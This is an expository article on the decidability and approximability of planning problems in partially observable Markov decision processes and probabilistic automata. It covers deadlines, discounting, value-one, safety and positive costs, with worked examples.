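Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared systems whose state is visible with systems whose state is partly hidden. When the state is visible, an algorithm can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time, whether the agent has a deadline, discounts future costs or cares about the average cost per step. When the state is partly hidden, the problem with a deadline is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, and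 most researchers expect none exists.

Suppose the agent has 50 steps and receives one of two observations after each action. A policy must then cover about $2^{50}$ histories, roughly $10^{15}$. An algorithm can still find the best expected reward with little memory, though it takes a long time, by exploring the tree of histories one branch at a time. It follows each branch of actions and observations to the last step and then works back up, keeping only a few partial results for each of the 50 levels. The problem is PSPACE-hard even when the question is only whether some policy incurs no cost before the deadline.

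Without a deadline, this search never reaches a last step from which to work back. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left that case open.

### Plans as words

Probabilistic planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a planner receives a list of actions with random effects and looks for a plan that reaches a goal with high enough probability. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999), Madani, Hanks and Condon used the emptiness theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether such a plan exists. They published a longer version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, in 2003. Rote lists this version among the publications that finally gave the Condon–Lipton proof in sufficient detail.

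Any PFA can be translated into a POMDP. The PFA's states become the POMDP's states, and its letters become the actions. Every state gives the same observation. An additional action, "stop", moves the agent from any accepting state to the goal and from any other state to a trap it can never leave.

Without observations, a deterministic policy is a word, and only the part before the first "stop" matters. The probability that the policy reaches the goal equals the probability that the PFA accepts that part. A plan with success probability above $\lambda$ therefore exists if and only if the automaton's language is not empty. The Condon–Lipton automaton does not need the extra "stop" action, because it accepts permanently as soon as one copy of the computation passes its test.

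Randomized policies do not change the answer. Without observations, a randomized policy amounts to a lottery over words, with weights fixed in advance. If $E_n$ is the event that the agent has reached the goal within $n$ steps, then in an automaton that accepts for good

$$\Pr(E_n) = \sum_{w} \mu(w)\,\Pr(w \text{ accepted}),$$

where $w$ ranges over the words of length $n$ and the weights $\mu(w)$ add up to 1. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. A policy that tosses a coin between a word with acceptance probability 0.3 and one with 0.6 succeeds with probability 0.45, and it would do better to drop the coin.

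The problem remains undecidable when the agent can observe that it has reached the goal, as real agents usually can. Until then, its only observation at every step is "not there yet", so it has nothing to react to, and afterwards it has nothing left to decide. The undecidable cases therefore include ordinary-looking ones, in which an agent with no other observations follows a fixed routine until it receives a signal that it has arrived.

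These blind POMDPs are a special case of POMDPs with informative observations, so no algorithm can handle the larger class either. Better observations may still make particular families of systems easier, and several later results depend on this.

### Rewards, averages and bad states

Madani and colleagues also proved undecidability for policies in infinite-horizon POMDPs under total reward, average reward, discounted reward and state avoidance, where the agent must keep away from certain states forever. Total reward needs no new construction, since the probability of reaching a goal is a special case of it. For average reward, each step in the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0. The long-run average is then 1 if the agent reaches the goal, however late, and 0 if it never does, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal.

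With discounting, the reward also depends on when the agent arrives, so a certain success in the distant future may be worth less than a small chance of success now. A threshold of 0 gets around this, because discounting shrinks a number without changing its sign. Let "stop" earn +½ in an accepting state and −½ in any other state, and let every other action earn 0. An agent that plays a word of length $n$ with acceptance probability $p$ and then stops expects

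$$\gamma^n\big(\tfrac12 p - \tfrac12(1-p)\big) = \gamma^n\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds ½, so the value is above 0 if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above ½. No algorithm can decide whether such a word exists.

In the same POMDP, the value is always *at least* 0, because an agent that never stops earns exactly 0. The reduction therefore doesn't show whether the "at least" version of the threshold question is decidable, and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* still lists that version as open in 2026.

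State avoidance needs more care, because an agent that keeps stalling might avoid the bad states forever without achieving anything. A random end to the run prevents this. Let the run end after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. If it ends on a step with reward $r$, the system enters the bad state with probability $(1-r)/2$ and a safe state otherwise. The discounted reward $D$ then reappears as a probability:

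$$\Pr(\text{avoid the bad state}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\,D.$$

With the rewards from the previous example, some policy avoids the bad state with probability above ½ if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above ½. Whether a policy can meet an exact safety threshold is therefore undecidable, as it is for a threshold on reaching a goal.

### Why an approximate answer is no easier

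The gap in the Condon–Lipton proof also rules out any algorithm for approximating the probability of reaching a goal. As Fijalkow and colleagues state, no algorithm can therefore distinguish POMDPs with a value above 2/3 from those with a value below 1/3.

This rules out any algorithm that computes the value of every POMDP with an error below 1/6. Its estimate would be above ½ whenever the value was above 2/3 and below ½ whenever the value was below 1/3, so comparing the estimate with ½ would tell the two groups apart. Values between 1/3 and 2/3 don't matter, because the construction never produces them. With the wider gaps that the automata proof allows, the same argument rules out any algorithm with a guaranteed error below ½.

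An algorithm also cannot guarantee a policy that is even a tenth as likely to succeed as the best one. Suppose an algorithm always returned a finite-state controller that met this standard. In the Condon–Lipton automata, the best success probability is above 0.99 if the machine halts and at most 0.01 if it does not. The controller would therefore succeed with probability above 0.099 in the first case and at most 0.01 in the second. A given controller's success probability is easy to compute, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

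The 1999 abstract says that the undecidability results also apply to the corresponding approximation problems, which is true for total reward but not for every objective in the abstract. For the long-run average, *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) also describes approximation as undecidable in general, even without observations. Discounted values, however, can be approximated, as the next calculation shows, and so can safety values, according to Fijalkow and colleagues. The reductions in the previous part are consistent with this, because they turn a wide gap in acceptance probabilities into a difference in discounted reward that may be arbitrarily small.

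### What discounting changes

If every reward lies between −$R$ and $R$, the rewards after the first $N$ steps can change a discounted total by at most

$$\varepsilon_N = R\,(\gamma^N + \gamma^{N+1} + \cdots) = \frac{\gamma^N R}{1-\gamma}.$$

An algorithm can therefore ignore everything after step $N$, solve the remaining problem with a deadline, and know how far off its answer might be. Take a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01. The condition is

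$$\frac{0.95^N}{0.05} \le 0.01, \quad\text{or}\quad 0.95^N \le 0.0005, \quad\text{so}\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.0005}{\ln 0.95} \approx 148.2.$$

A deadline of 149 steps is enough, whatever the POMDP's structure. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same tolerance requires 917 steps, and with 0.999 it requires 11,508. The required deadline grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so these calculations give no method for the undiscounted problem.

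The problem remains hard to solve even with a guaranteed deadline. With two possible observations at each step, 149 steps allow about $7 \times 10^{44}$ histories, and the deadline problem is PSPACE-complete. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum. Some of these results are unconditional, while others assume that certain complexity classes are different, as most researchers believe. Discounted planners that work well in practice thus rely on the structure of the problems they are given.

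The best expected discounted reward over an infinite horizon can be computed to any precision, but no algorithm can always decide whether it exceeds a threshold of 0, because the two may be exactly equal. Let $V_N$ be the best expected discounted reward from the first $N$ steps. The true value lies between $V_N - \varepsilon_N$ and $V_N + \varepsilon_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks to 0 as $N$ grows. If the true value differs from the threshold, this interval eventually lies entirely on one side of it, which settles the question. If they are equal, the interval contains the threshold for every $N$.

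The reduction with the "stop" action produces such ties. With the Condon–Lipton automaton, a machine that never halts gives a value of exactly 0, while one that halts gives a positive but often minute value. The word that made the automaton accept a three-step computation contained 1.3 million copies of that computation. With a discount factor of 0.95, playing this word and then stopping earns less than $10^{-22{,}000}$. An approximation algorithm correctly returns 0, within its tolerance, in both cases, and a user who cares about money or fuel loses nothing by treating them alike.

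Chatterjee and colleagues found the same combination without discounting, for a class of unobservable systems they call ergodic. An algorithm can approximate the long-run average value of these systems, but the exact threshold problem remains undecidable. The definition of ergodic draws on the theory of matrix products. Roughly, the starting state of such a system has little influence after a long sequence of actions, much as the distant future matters little under discounting.

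| Objective | Does some policy exceed the threshold? | Can the value be approximated? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before a deadline | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Probability of reaching a goal, or total reward | Undecidable | No |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | No |
| Discounted reward | Undecidable | Yes |
| Probability of avoiding bad states forever | Undecidable | Yes |

The negative result for total reward depends on the agent being able to wait at no cost. The reduction does not penalise a word for containing many copies, even $10^{60}$ of them. If every step has a positive cost, such words become expensive and the least expected cost can be approximated.

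### Why upper bounds cannot always converge

For the undiscounted goal problem, searching through ever longer policies confirms every "yes" but is inefficient. With two actions, two observations and five steps, a policy consists of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 separate choices, so there are $2^{31}$ policies, about two billion. The tree exploration described for 1987 gives the same information faster, since it computes $V_n$, the best probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps, without listing the policies. For every POMDP, the numbers $V_1, V_2, V_3, \dots$ are computable lower bounds that never decrease and converge to the true value $V$.

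No method can compute upper bounds that converge to $V$ for every POMDP. If a method could produce correct upper bounds $U_1, U_2, U_3, \dots$ converging to $V$, one could run it alongside the lower bounds $V_n$ and stop once $U_n - V_n$ fell below 0.01. This would approximate the value of every POMDP to within 0.01, which is impossible because of the gap.

The statement "some policy exceeds $\lambda$" is semi-decidable, but "no policy exceeds $\lambda$" is not. Suppose a procedure could confirm, in finite time, every true statement of the second form. We could alternate its steps with those of a search for a policy that exceeds $\lambda$. One of the two would eventually stop and give the answer, so the threshold problem would be decidable, which it is not.

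A tool's upper bound can also stay almost as far from the true value as possible. Suppose a tool whose upper bounds are always correct is run on POMDPs built from the Condon–Lipton automata. If the encoded machine halts, the value is above 0.99, so the bound must stay above 0.99 forever. If the bound eventually dropped to 0.99 or lower for every machine that does not halt, running the tool while simulating the machine would solve the halting problem, because the drop would confirm that the machine never halts and the simulation would confirm that it does. So for some machines that never halt, the bound never drops. An attacker can breach each of the corresponding systems with probability at most 0.01, but the tool reports an upper bound above 0.99 however long it runs.

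Every tool fails on infinitely many systems. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of them to the tool to get one that never fails. Different tools may fail on different systems, though, and a new technique can always succeed on some system where an old one failed.

This argument limits the guarantees a verification tool can offer, but it does not predict how well a tool will work on a particular protocol or robot. Fijalkow and colleagues note that PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs for verifying random systems, compute correct lower and upper bounds on undiscounted reachability in POMDPs, but that these bounds are not guaranteed to converge in general. No improvement to the software could guarantee convergence for all POMDPs. Developers can instead aim for tight bounds on the models people build, or prove convergence for a restricted class of models.

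### Risk, uncertain probabilities and opponents

In October 2026, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* extended the undecidability results to risk-sensitive agents and to systems whose probabilities are not known exactly. It begins with a version of the gap for POMDPs with a single observation. For any two rational numbers $a < b$ between 0 and 1, an algorithm can turn a two-counter machine into a POMDP in which some policy reaches the goal with probability above $b$ if the machine halts, and no policy reaches it with probability above $a$ if the machine does not. With $a = ¼$ and $b = ¾$, the threshold ½ separates the two cases for every machine. Because no value falls between ¼ and ¾, testing for a value above ½ is equivalent to testing for a value of at least ½.

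This adds little for the expected reward, because emptiness was already known to be undecidable for every fixed cut-point. The main advance is for other ways of scoring a policy. Suppose reaching the goal earns $v$ and failing earns 0. Any score that depends only on the distribution of the total reward is then a function of the probability $p$ of success. If the score rises with $p$, a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on $p$.

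Consider an investor who subtracts the variance of the reward from its mean. With $v = ½$, the score is

$$\frac{p}{2} - \frac{p(1-p)}{4},$$

which is about 0.08 at $p = ¼$ and 0.33 at $p = ¾$. A threshold of 0.2 separates the two cases, so no algorithm can decide whether some policy scores above 0.2. The size of the reward matters here. With $v = 2$, the score would be $4p^2 - 2p$, which falls at first as $p$ rises, because a small chance of success adds more variance than reward. The proof therefore chooses $v$ small enough for the score to increase throughout.

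The same method shows that the threshold problem for conditional value at risk, the average reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, is undecidable even with discounting. If entering the goal gives a reward of 1, the discounted reward is positive on every run that reaches the goal, however late, and 0 on every other run. The average over the worst half of outcomes is therefore positive exactly when the agent reaches the goal with probability above ½. As with the "stop" action, the difference between a positive average and 0 can be too small to detect by approximation. The paper leaves the threshold problems open for discounted mean-variance and for entropic risk, which weights outcomes exponentially.

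In a robust POMDP, the transition probabilities need not be known exactly. Each action in each state has a set of possible distributions over the next state, and an adversarial environment picks one at every step. For example, an analyst might know only that a lock opens with probability between 0.6 and 0.8. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which every set contains one distribution, so all of the undecidability results also apply to robust POMDPs.

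They also carry over to partially observable stochastic games, in which two players with limited information take turns. To turn a robust POMDP into such a game, the paper splits each step in two. The agent chooses an action, and then an opponent chooses one of the extreme distributions in the set. By randomizing among these, the opponent can produce every distribution the environment could have chosen. For the lock, the extremes are 0.6 and 0.8, and a fair coin toss between them produces 0.7. The translation preserves the whole distribution of rewards up to a constant factor. For example, the long-run average is halved because the agent's half of each step earns nothing.

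The positive results also hold in these larger models. With a deadline, the threshold problem for a robust POMDP is to decide whether the agent has action probabilities such that, for all choices by the environment, a certain polynomial inequality holds. Alfred Tarski's decision method for the algebra of real numbers can settle every question of this form, so the problem is decidable for expected reward. A discounted sum can still be cut off after $N$ steps, because the bound $\varepsilon_N$ holds on every run no matter who chose the probabilities. The exact complexity of the deadline problem for robust POMDPs is still open. The problem is PSPACE-hard, and Tarski's method can take far more time and memory than problems in PSPACE require.

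## Certainty, near-certainty and safety: where the limits lie

The undecidability results for reaching a goal concern thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, and the question can be easier at the ends of that range. Some policy reaches the goal with probability above 0 exactly when a path leads there from a possible starting state, since an agent that plays the actions along that path, whatever it observes, has some chance of success. Deciding whether some policy reaches the goal almost surely, meaning with probability exactly 1, is harder but still possible. Fijalkow and colleagues credit this result to a 2012 paper by Christel Baier, Marcus Größer and Nathalie Bertrand.

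### Why the support is enough

Suppose a policy reaches the goal almost surely from a belief that gives state A probability 0.99 and state B probability 0.01. Its success probability is a weighted average of its success probabilities from A and from B, so it is 1 only if both are 1. The same policy therefore succeeds almost surely from any other belief with support {A, B}, such as 0.5 and 0.5. Whether a policy succeeds almost surely depends only on the support of the belief, and a POMDP with $n$ states has at most $2^n - 1$ supports.

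Supports can be updated without any arithmetic on probabilities. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the support $U$ becomes

$$U_{a,o} = \{\, s' : O(o \mid s',a) > 0 \text{ and } T(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in U \,\}.$$

Assume that the agent notices when it reaches the goal. The algorithm starts with a list of all supports and repeats two steps:

1. Allow an action at a support $U$ only if every observation that might follow leads to a support still on the list.
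2. Delete $U$ if it contains a state from which no run of allowed actions leads to the goal.

The algorithm stops when a round deletes nothing. From each remaining support, the agent can choose among the allowed actions at random. Whatever the true state is, some path of allowed actions leads to the goal, and the agent follows it with positive probability. There are finitely many combinations of state and support, so the agent reaches the goal with at least a fixed probability $p > 0$ in every block of a fixed number of steps. The probability of failing in all of the first $k$ blocks is at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to 0. The algorithm never deletes a support from which almost-sure success is possible, because a policy that succeeds almost surely never risks entering a hopeless support.

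Suppose the wrong door in the two-door problem leads to a trap with no way out, and costs don't matter. Looking still gives the correct signal with probability 0.85. The first round deletes the support {trap}. At {left, right}, opening either door might now lead to a deleted support, so the only allowed action is to look. Looking alone never reaches the goal, so the second round deletes {left, right} as well, which means that no policy succeeds almost surely.

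The agent now has a torch that works with probability 0.1 at each attempt and, when it works, shows where the goal is. The agent can try the torch until it works, about ten times on average, and then open the correct door. The algorithm keeps {left, right} because using the torch is allowed there and can lead to {left} or {right}. The answer would be the same if the torch worked once in a million attempts.

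The number of supports grows quickly with the number of states and can reach 1,023 for ten states and more than a billion for thirty. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some inputs. The policy only has to track the current support, so it is a finite-state controller, though possibly a very large one.

### Arbitrarily close to certainty

Without the torch, the agent can look until one side leads by $k$ signals and then open that door. It succeeds with probability 0.97 when $k = 2$ and 0.9998 when $k = 5$. This probability approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so the value is 1, although no policy attains it. If the signals were correct only half the time, looking would be useless and the value would be ½. Both versions have the same supports, so no algorithm that uses only supports can distinguish them.

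The value-one problem asks whether policies can bring the probability of reaching the goal arbitrarily close to 1. Bertoni conjectured in 1974 that the problem was decidable for PFAs, but Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that it is not. Their proof uses an automaton with a parameter $x$ strictly between 0 and 1. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2015) describes a version with five states: the three below, plus an accepting state and a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves once it enters them. The names of the two letters come from Fijalkow.

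| State | On the letter *sim* | On the letter *check* |
|---|---|---|
| C (start) | stay in C | go to L or R, each with probability ½ |
| L | stay with probability $x$, otherwise return to C | accept |
| R | stay with probability $1-x$, otherwise return to C | reject |

A round consists of one *check* followed by $n$ copies of *sim*. At the end of it, the automaton is in L with probability $p_n = \tfrac12 x^n$, in R with probability $q_n = \tfrac12(1-x)^n$, and otherwise back in C. The next *check* turns L into acceptance and R into rejection, or starts a new round from C. After $N$ rounds and a final *check*, the acceptance probability is

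$$\frac{p_n}{p_n+q_n}\,\Big(1-(1-p_n-q_n)^N\Big).$$

The first factor is the probability that a decision, once reached, is favourable. If $x > ½$, it tends to 1 as $n$ grows, because $q_n/p_n = ((1-x)/x)^n$ tends to 0. The second factor is the probability of reaching a decision. Decisions become rarer as $n$ grows, but with $N = 2^n$ rounds this factor also tends to 1. For $x = 0.6$, the acceptance probability is 0.94 with $n = 10$ and 1,024 rounds, and 0.9997 with $n = 20$ and about a million rounds. With $n = 10$ and only ten rounds, it would be 0.03.

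If $x \le ½$, the automaton is never more likely to be in L than in R, so no word has an acceptance probability above ½, and the word *check check* achieves ½. The value is therefore ½ when $x \le ½$ and 1 when $x > ½$. At $x = 0.501$ the value is 1, but odds of 99 to 1 in favour of acceptance require about 1,150 copies of *sim* per round, and a decision then takes more than $10^{345}$ rounds on average.

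The same transitions have positive probability for every $x$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the supports do not depend on $x$. Repeating *sim* eventually moves the automaton from either L or R to C. When $x > ½$, it leaves L more slowly than R. The agent can exploit this difference in speed, which the supports do not show.

### From the parameter to undecidability

The undecidability proof replaces each *sim* with a run of an arbitrary PFA on a word the agent chooses, so that the word's acceptance probability takes the place of $x$. The proof from Post's problem used the same automaton to widen the margins. The automaton's value is 1 if the simulated PFA accepts some word with probability above ½, and at most ½ otherwise, so an algorithm for the value-one problem would decide emptiness.

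Rote explains that the 2010 construction was more delicate because it flipped a single coin at the beginning. After heads, the automaton accepts if all the simulated runs in some round accept, and rejects if the input ends first. After tails, it rejects if all the runs in some round reject, and accepts if the input ends first. The number of rounds must therefore be neither too small nor too large. With $x = 0.6$ and 20 runs per round, the acceptance probability is 0.52 after 1,000 rounds, 0.999 after 200,000 and back to 0.50 after a billion.

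Rote also found a small error in both versions. If some word can return the simulated PFA to its start state, the agent can play *check* too early, and the new automaton may accept an input it should reject. Adding a new start state to which the simulated PFA never returns fixes the error.

The 2015 paper by Fijalkow and colleagues gives a more refined algorithm that depends only on which transitions are possible. For sequences of ever longer words, it works out which transitions keep a positive probability in the limit. Whenever it reports a value of 1, it is correct. But it must give the same answer for $x = 0.5$ and $x = 0.6$, and "yes" would be wrong for 0.5, so it wrongly answers "no" for 0.6. The paper proves that the algorithm is always correct for leaktight automata, for which the value-one problem is PSPACE-complete.

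Restricting the amount of randomness does not, in general, make the value 1 problem decidable. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011) proved in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* that it remains undecidable for automata with only one probabilistic transition.

The value-one problem is even harder than emptiness. A device that could determine whether any given program halts would settle emptiness, because it could determine whether a search for an accepted word ever stops. It would not settle the value-one problem, which *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) places one level higher in the standard classification of undecidable problems. For any single tolerance $\varepsilon$, the device could determine whether some word has an acceptance probability above $1-\varepsilon$, but a value of 1 requires such a word for every $\varepsilon$.

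### Avoiding a bad state

In a safety problem, the agent tries to minimise its risk, which is the probability of ever reaching a bad state. If policies can bring the risk arbitrarily close to 0, some policy has a risk of exactly 0. This is because the agent has finitely many actions at each step, and at least one of them leaves the least achievable risk unchanged on average. The agent can keep choosing such actions forever, since a run that never ends counts as a success. At the doors with the trap, however, the agent must eventually open one, and waiting for a lead of one more signal would always have improved its chances.

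Supports are therefore enough to decide whether zero risk is possible. An algorithm first deletes every support that contains the bad state. It then repeatedly deletes supports at which every action might lead to a deleted support, until no more can be deleted. The agent can avoid the bad state with certainty from the supports that remain.

For other risks, Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues prove in *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2026) that an algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state in any POMDP, to any tolerance. The probability gap in the Condon–Lipton proof rules out such an algorithm for the highest achievable probability.

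### Decisiveness and the two bounds

The proof builds on decisiveness, a property of Markov chains that Parosh Aziz Abdulla, Noomene Ben Henda and Richard Mayr introduced in 2007. A chain is decisive if, with probability 1, a run either reaches the target or enters a state from which the target is unreachable. Every finite chain is decisive, but an infinite one may not be. One example is a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … that starts at 1, has 0 as its target, and steps up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3. The walker reaches 0 with probability ½ and otherwise drifts upwards forever, although it always remains possible to reach 0.

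In a decision process, an agent that minimises its risk has nothing more to fear once it enters the avoid set, the set of states from which some policy avoids the bad state with certainty. Bertrand and colleagues call a process inf-decisive if, under every policy, the run almost surely reaches either the bad state or the avoid set. Until it does, call the run undecided. The algorithm explores the process to depth $n$ and computes two bounds on the least risk:

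$$r_n^- = \min_\sigma \Pr{}^{\sigma}(\text{bad within } n \text{ steps}), \qquad r_n^+ = \min_\sigma \Pr{}^{\sigma}(\text{bad within } n \text{ steps, or undecided after } n).$$

The lower bound counts undecided runs as safe, and the upper bound counts them as failures. As $n$ grows, the lower bound never decreases and the upper bound never increases. The difference between them is at most the greatest probability, over all policies, that the run is still undecided after $n$ steps. If the process is inf-decisive and each state has finitely many actions, this probability tends to 0, so the bounds converge to the same value.

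The same approach can fail for an agent that wants to reach the target, even when it sees the state. Suppose the agent can either wait or make a single attempt, which leads to the target or to a trap with probability ½ each. The greatest probability of reaching the target is ½, and the lower bound reaches this value after one step. The upper bound counts undecided runs as possible successes, so it stays at 1 because the agent can always wait. For an agent that wants to avoid the target, waiting forever succeeds with certainty, so the starting state is already in the avoid set and the risk is 0. A different method makes the upper bound converge to the true value for finite, fully visible systems, but no method can do so for every POMDP.

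### Beliefs that are almost safe

A POMDP's belief MDP is not always inf-decisive. For example, a machine starts out sound or faulty, with probability ½ each. A sound machine stays sound. At each step, a faulty machine breaks down, repairs itself or stays faulty, with probability 1/3 each. The agent can only keep the machine running and observes only breakdowns. A faulty machine eventually breaks down with probability ½, so the overall risk of a breakdown is ¼.

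As long as no breakdown occurs, the belief that the machine is sound keeps rising, from 0.5 to 0.8 to about 0.93, as in an example by Bertrand and colleagues. It never reaches 1, so the run never enters the avoid set. The lower bound rises towards ¼, but the upper bound stays at 1.

The remedy is to treat a belief as safe if it gives probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ to a set of states from which the agent can avoid the bad state with certainty. With $\varepsilon = 1/8$, the threshold is 0.875, and the machine's belief meets it after two steps by giving such states probability 0.93. By then the machine has broken down with probability 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, and no run is undecided, so both bounds equal 2/9. Ignoring the remaining risk lowers the result by at most $\varepsilon$, so the true risk lies between 0.222 and 0.347.

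This change makes the process inf-decisive for every POMDP. Take a belief that does not count as safe, and set aside each state whose probability is below $\varepsilon/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The states set aside have a total probability below $\varepsilon$, so the rest have more than $1-\varepsilon$. The agent cannot avoid the bad state with certainty from the rest, because otherwise the belief would have counted as safe. Every policy therefore runs some risk from there. Bertrand and colleagues show that the probability of reaching the bad state from any such belief is at least

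$$\beta = (1-\varepsilon)\,\min\!\Big(\nu, \frac{\varepsilon}{|S|}\Big)^{2^{|S|+1}},$$

where $\nu$ is the smallest positive probability in the model. A run that never reaches a safe belief faces this risk again and again, so it ends in the bad state with probability 1.

The proof uses minimisation where every policy runs a risk. An agent trying to minimise its risk cannot remain undecided forever, because each further stretch outside the safe beliefs carries a risk of at least $\beta$. An agent trying to reach the state, however, may be able to postpone its attempt without penalty, and may gain by doing so. In the automaton with parameter $x$, for example, the best words consist almost entirely of rounds without a decision.

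Convergence may be slow because $\beta$ can be tiny. For the machine, $\beta$ is about $7 \times 10^{-23}$, although two steps were enough. To approximate the least risk within a tolerance, the algorithm allots half the tolerance to treating beliefs as safe and half to the gap between the bounds. It also yields a policy that follows the best choices found in the exploration until it reaches a belief that counts as safe. It then switches to the policy that avoids the bad state with certainty from the states that hold most of the probability.

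### Designers, attackers and the exact threshold

The exact threshold problem for safety remains undecidable, as the reduction from discounted rewards showed. The two bounds settle every case except the one where the minimum risk equals the limit.

A designer can work around ties by accepting a risk slightly above the limit. Suppose the risk limit is 0.300 and the designer computes the least risk with a tolerance of 0.001. If the lower bound is above 0.300, no policy meets the limit. Otherwise, the algorithm provides a policy with a risk of at most 0.301.

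When an attacker is trying to reach a critical state, the verifier needs to know the greatest probability of reaching it, which no algorithm can approximate in general. The least probability is not a substitute, because it can be low even when the greatest is high, and the attacker will not choose the safest policy. But some attackers succeed by avoiding a state, such as an intruder who must never set off an alarm. The intruder's greatest chance of evading the alarm forever is 1 minus the least probability of setting it off, so the verifier can approximate it. Designers also need the greatest probability of reaching a state when, for example, they want to know how likely a robot is to reach a charging station under the best policy.

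## Positive costs make the minimum cost approximable, 2014 onwards

Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, proved that if every step before the goal has a positive cost, an algorithm can compute the minimum expected cost to within any tolerance. This works because every delay in reaching the goal adds to the total cost.

They consider only policies that reach the goal almost surely. With positive costs, this excludes only policies whose expected cost is infinite, because a policy that might never reach the goal has a positive chance of accumulating cost forever. They also assume all costs are whole numbers, so each step costs at least 1. Fractional costs can be multiplied by a common denominator first.

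### Costs of either sign

If some steps can have negative costs, the minimum cost cannot be approximated. The proof by Chatterjee and colleagues turns any PFA into a game that the agent can play as often as it likes. The agent enters a word letter by letter, and the costs of the letters cancel out. It then declares the word finished, which costs −1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 1 otherwise. The automaton returns to its start, and the agent can either enter another word or move to the goal at a cost of 1.

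Suppose some word has an acceptance probability of 0.51. Each round lowers the expected cost by 0.02, so a thousand rounds followed by the exit have an expected cost of 1 − 20 = −19. More rounds lower it without limit, so the value is −∞. If no word has an acceptance probability above ½, no round lowers the expected cost, and the agent's best choice is to exit immediately at a cost of 1. An algorithm that approximated the value to any tolerance could distinguish 1 from −∞ and so decide PFA emptiness. The construction uses a single observation, and every step before the goal costs either 1 or −1.

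### Why a finite horizon is enough

With positive costs, the algorithm needs a fallback policy whose cost it can compute. It uses the random policy from the test for almost-sure reachability, which chooses uniformly among the actions allowed at each belief support. This policy is a finite-state controller, so its expected cost can be computed by solving a set of linear equations. Let $U$ be the largest expected cost of this policy over all supports that the test keeps and all states in them.

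Now choose a number of steps $k$. Among policies that use only allowed actions, find one with the least expected cost over the first $k$ steps, and call that cost $T_k$. Follow this policy for $k$ steps, then switch to the fallback if the run is still going. Let $\alpha_k$ be the probability that it is. Three facts give the result:

- $T_k \le V$, because no policy pays more in its first $k$ steps than it pays in total.
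- $k\,\alpha_k \le T_k$, because every run that is still going has paid at least $k$.
- The combined policy costs at most $T_k + \alpha_k U$.

Since $V$ is at most $U$, the first two facts give $\alpha_k \le U/k$. Hence

$$V \;\le\; \text{cost of the combined policy} \;\le\; T_k + \alpha_k U \;\le\; V + \frac{U^2}{k}.$$

With $k \ge U^2/\varepsilon$, the combined policy costs at most $\varepsilon$ more than the value. This reduces the problem without a time limit to one with a deadline, which an algorithm can solve.

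The restriction to allowed actions is essential because minimising cost over $k$ steps does not account for later steps. Without the restriction, the policy might take a low-cost action that leads into a trap from which no fallback could reach the goal.

In the two-door problem, all three actions are always allowed, so the fallback looks, opens the correct door or opens the wrong door with probability 1/3 each. Each step costs (1 + 1 + 5)/3 = 7/3 on average and ends the run with probability 1/3, so the fallback's expected cost is 7 wherever the goal is. For a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a horizon of 49/0.1 = 490 steps.

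The algorithm can usually stop much earlier by calculating $\alpha_k$ instead of relying on the bound $U/k$. It tries $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and stops when $\alpha_k U \le \varepsilon$ for an absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$, or when $\alpha_k U \le \varepsilon\,T_k$ for a relative tolerance $\varepsilon$.

### The two doors, settled

The costs $T_k$ come from value iteration, which starts with a cost of 0 at every belief when no steps are left. With one step left, the minimum cost is 1 at every belief, achieved by looking. With two steps left and a belief of 0.85 in one side, opening that door costs 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (5 + 1) = 1.75, where the added 1 is for a further step after a mistake. Looking twice would cost 2. Further iterations give the following figures.

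| Steps | Least cost from a belief of 0.85 | Least cost from the start | Chance that the run is still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2.0125 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 2.035 | 3.0125 | 0.0225 |

The last column describes a run from the start under the best policy for that number of steps. Each figure for the start equals the cost of one look plus the figure for a belief of 0.85 in the row above.

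Every policy has an expected cost of at least 3.0125 over its first five steps, and later costs only add to this. Therefore, no policy has an expected cost of 3 or less, no matter how much memory it uses or how irregular it is.

Five steps also satisfy the stopping rule for a relative tolerance of 10%, since 0.0225 × 7 is about 0.16, which is less than 10% of 3.0125, or about 0.30. The algorithm returns a policy that alternates between looking and opening the door just signalled, and acts at random if the run is still going after five steps. The policy's expected cost is 3.0125 + 0.1575 = 3.17. An absolute tolerance of 0.1 takes seven steps instead of 490.

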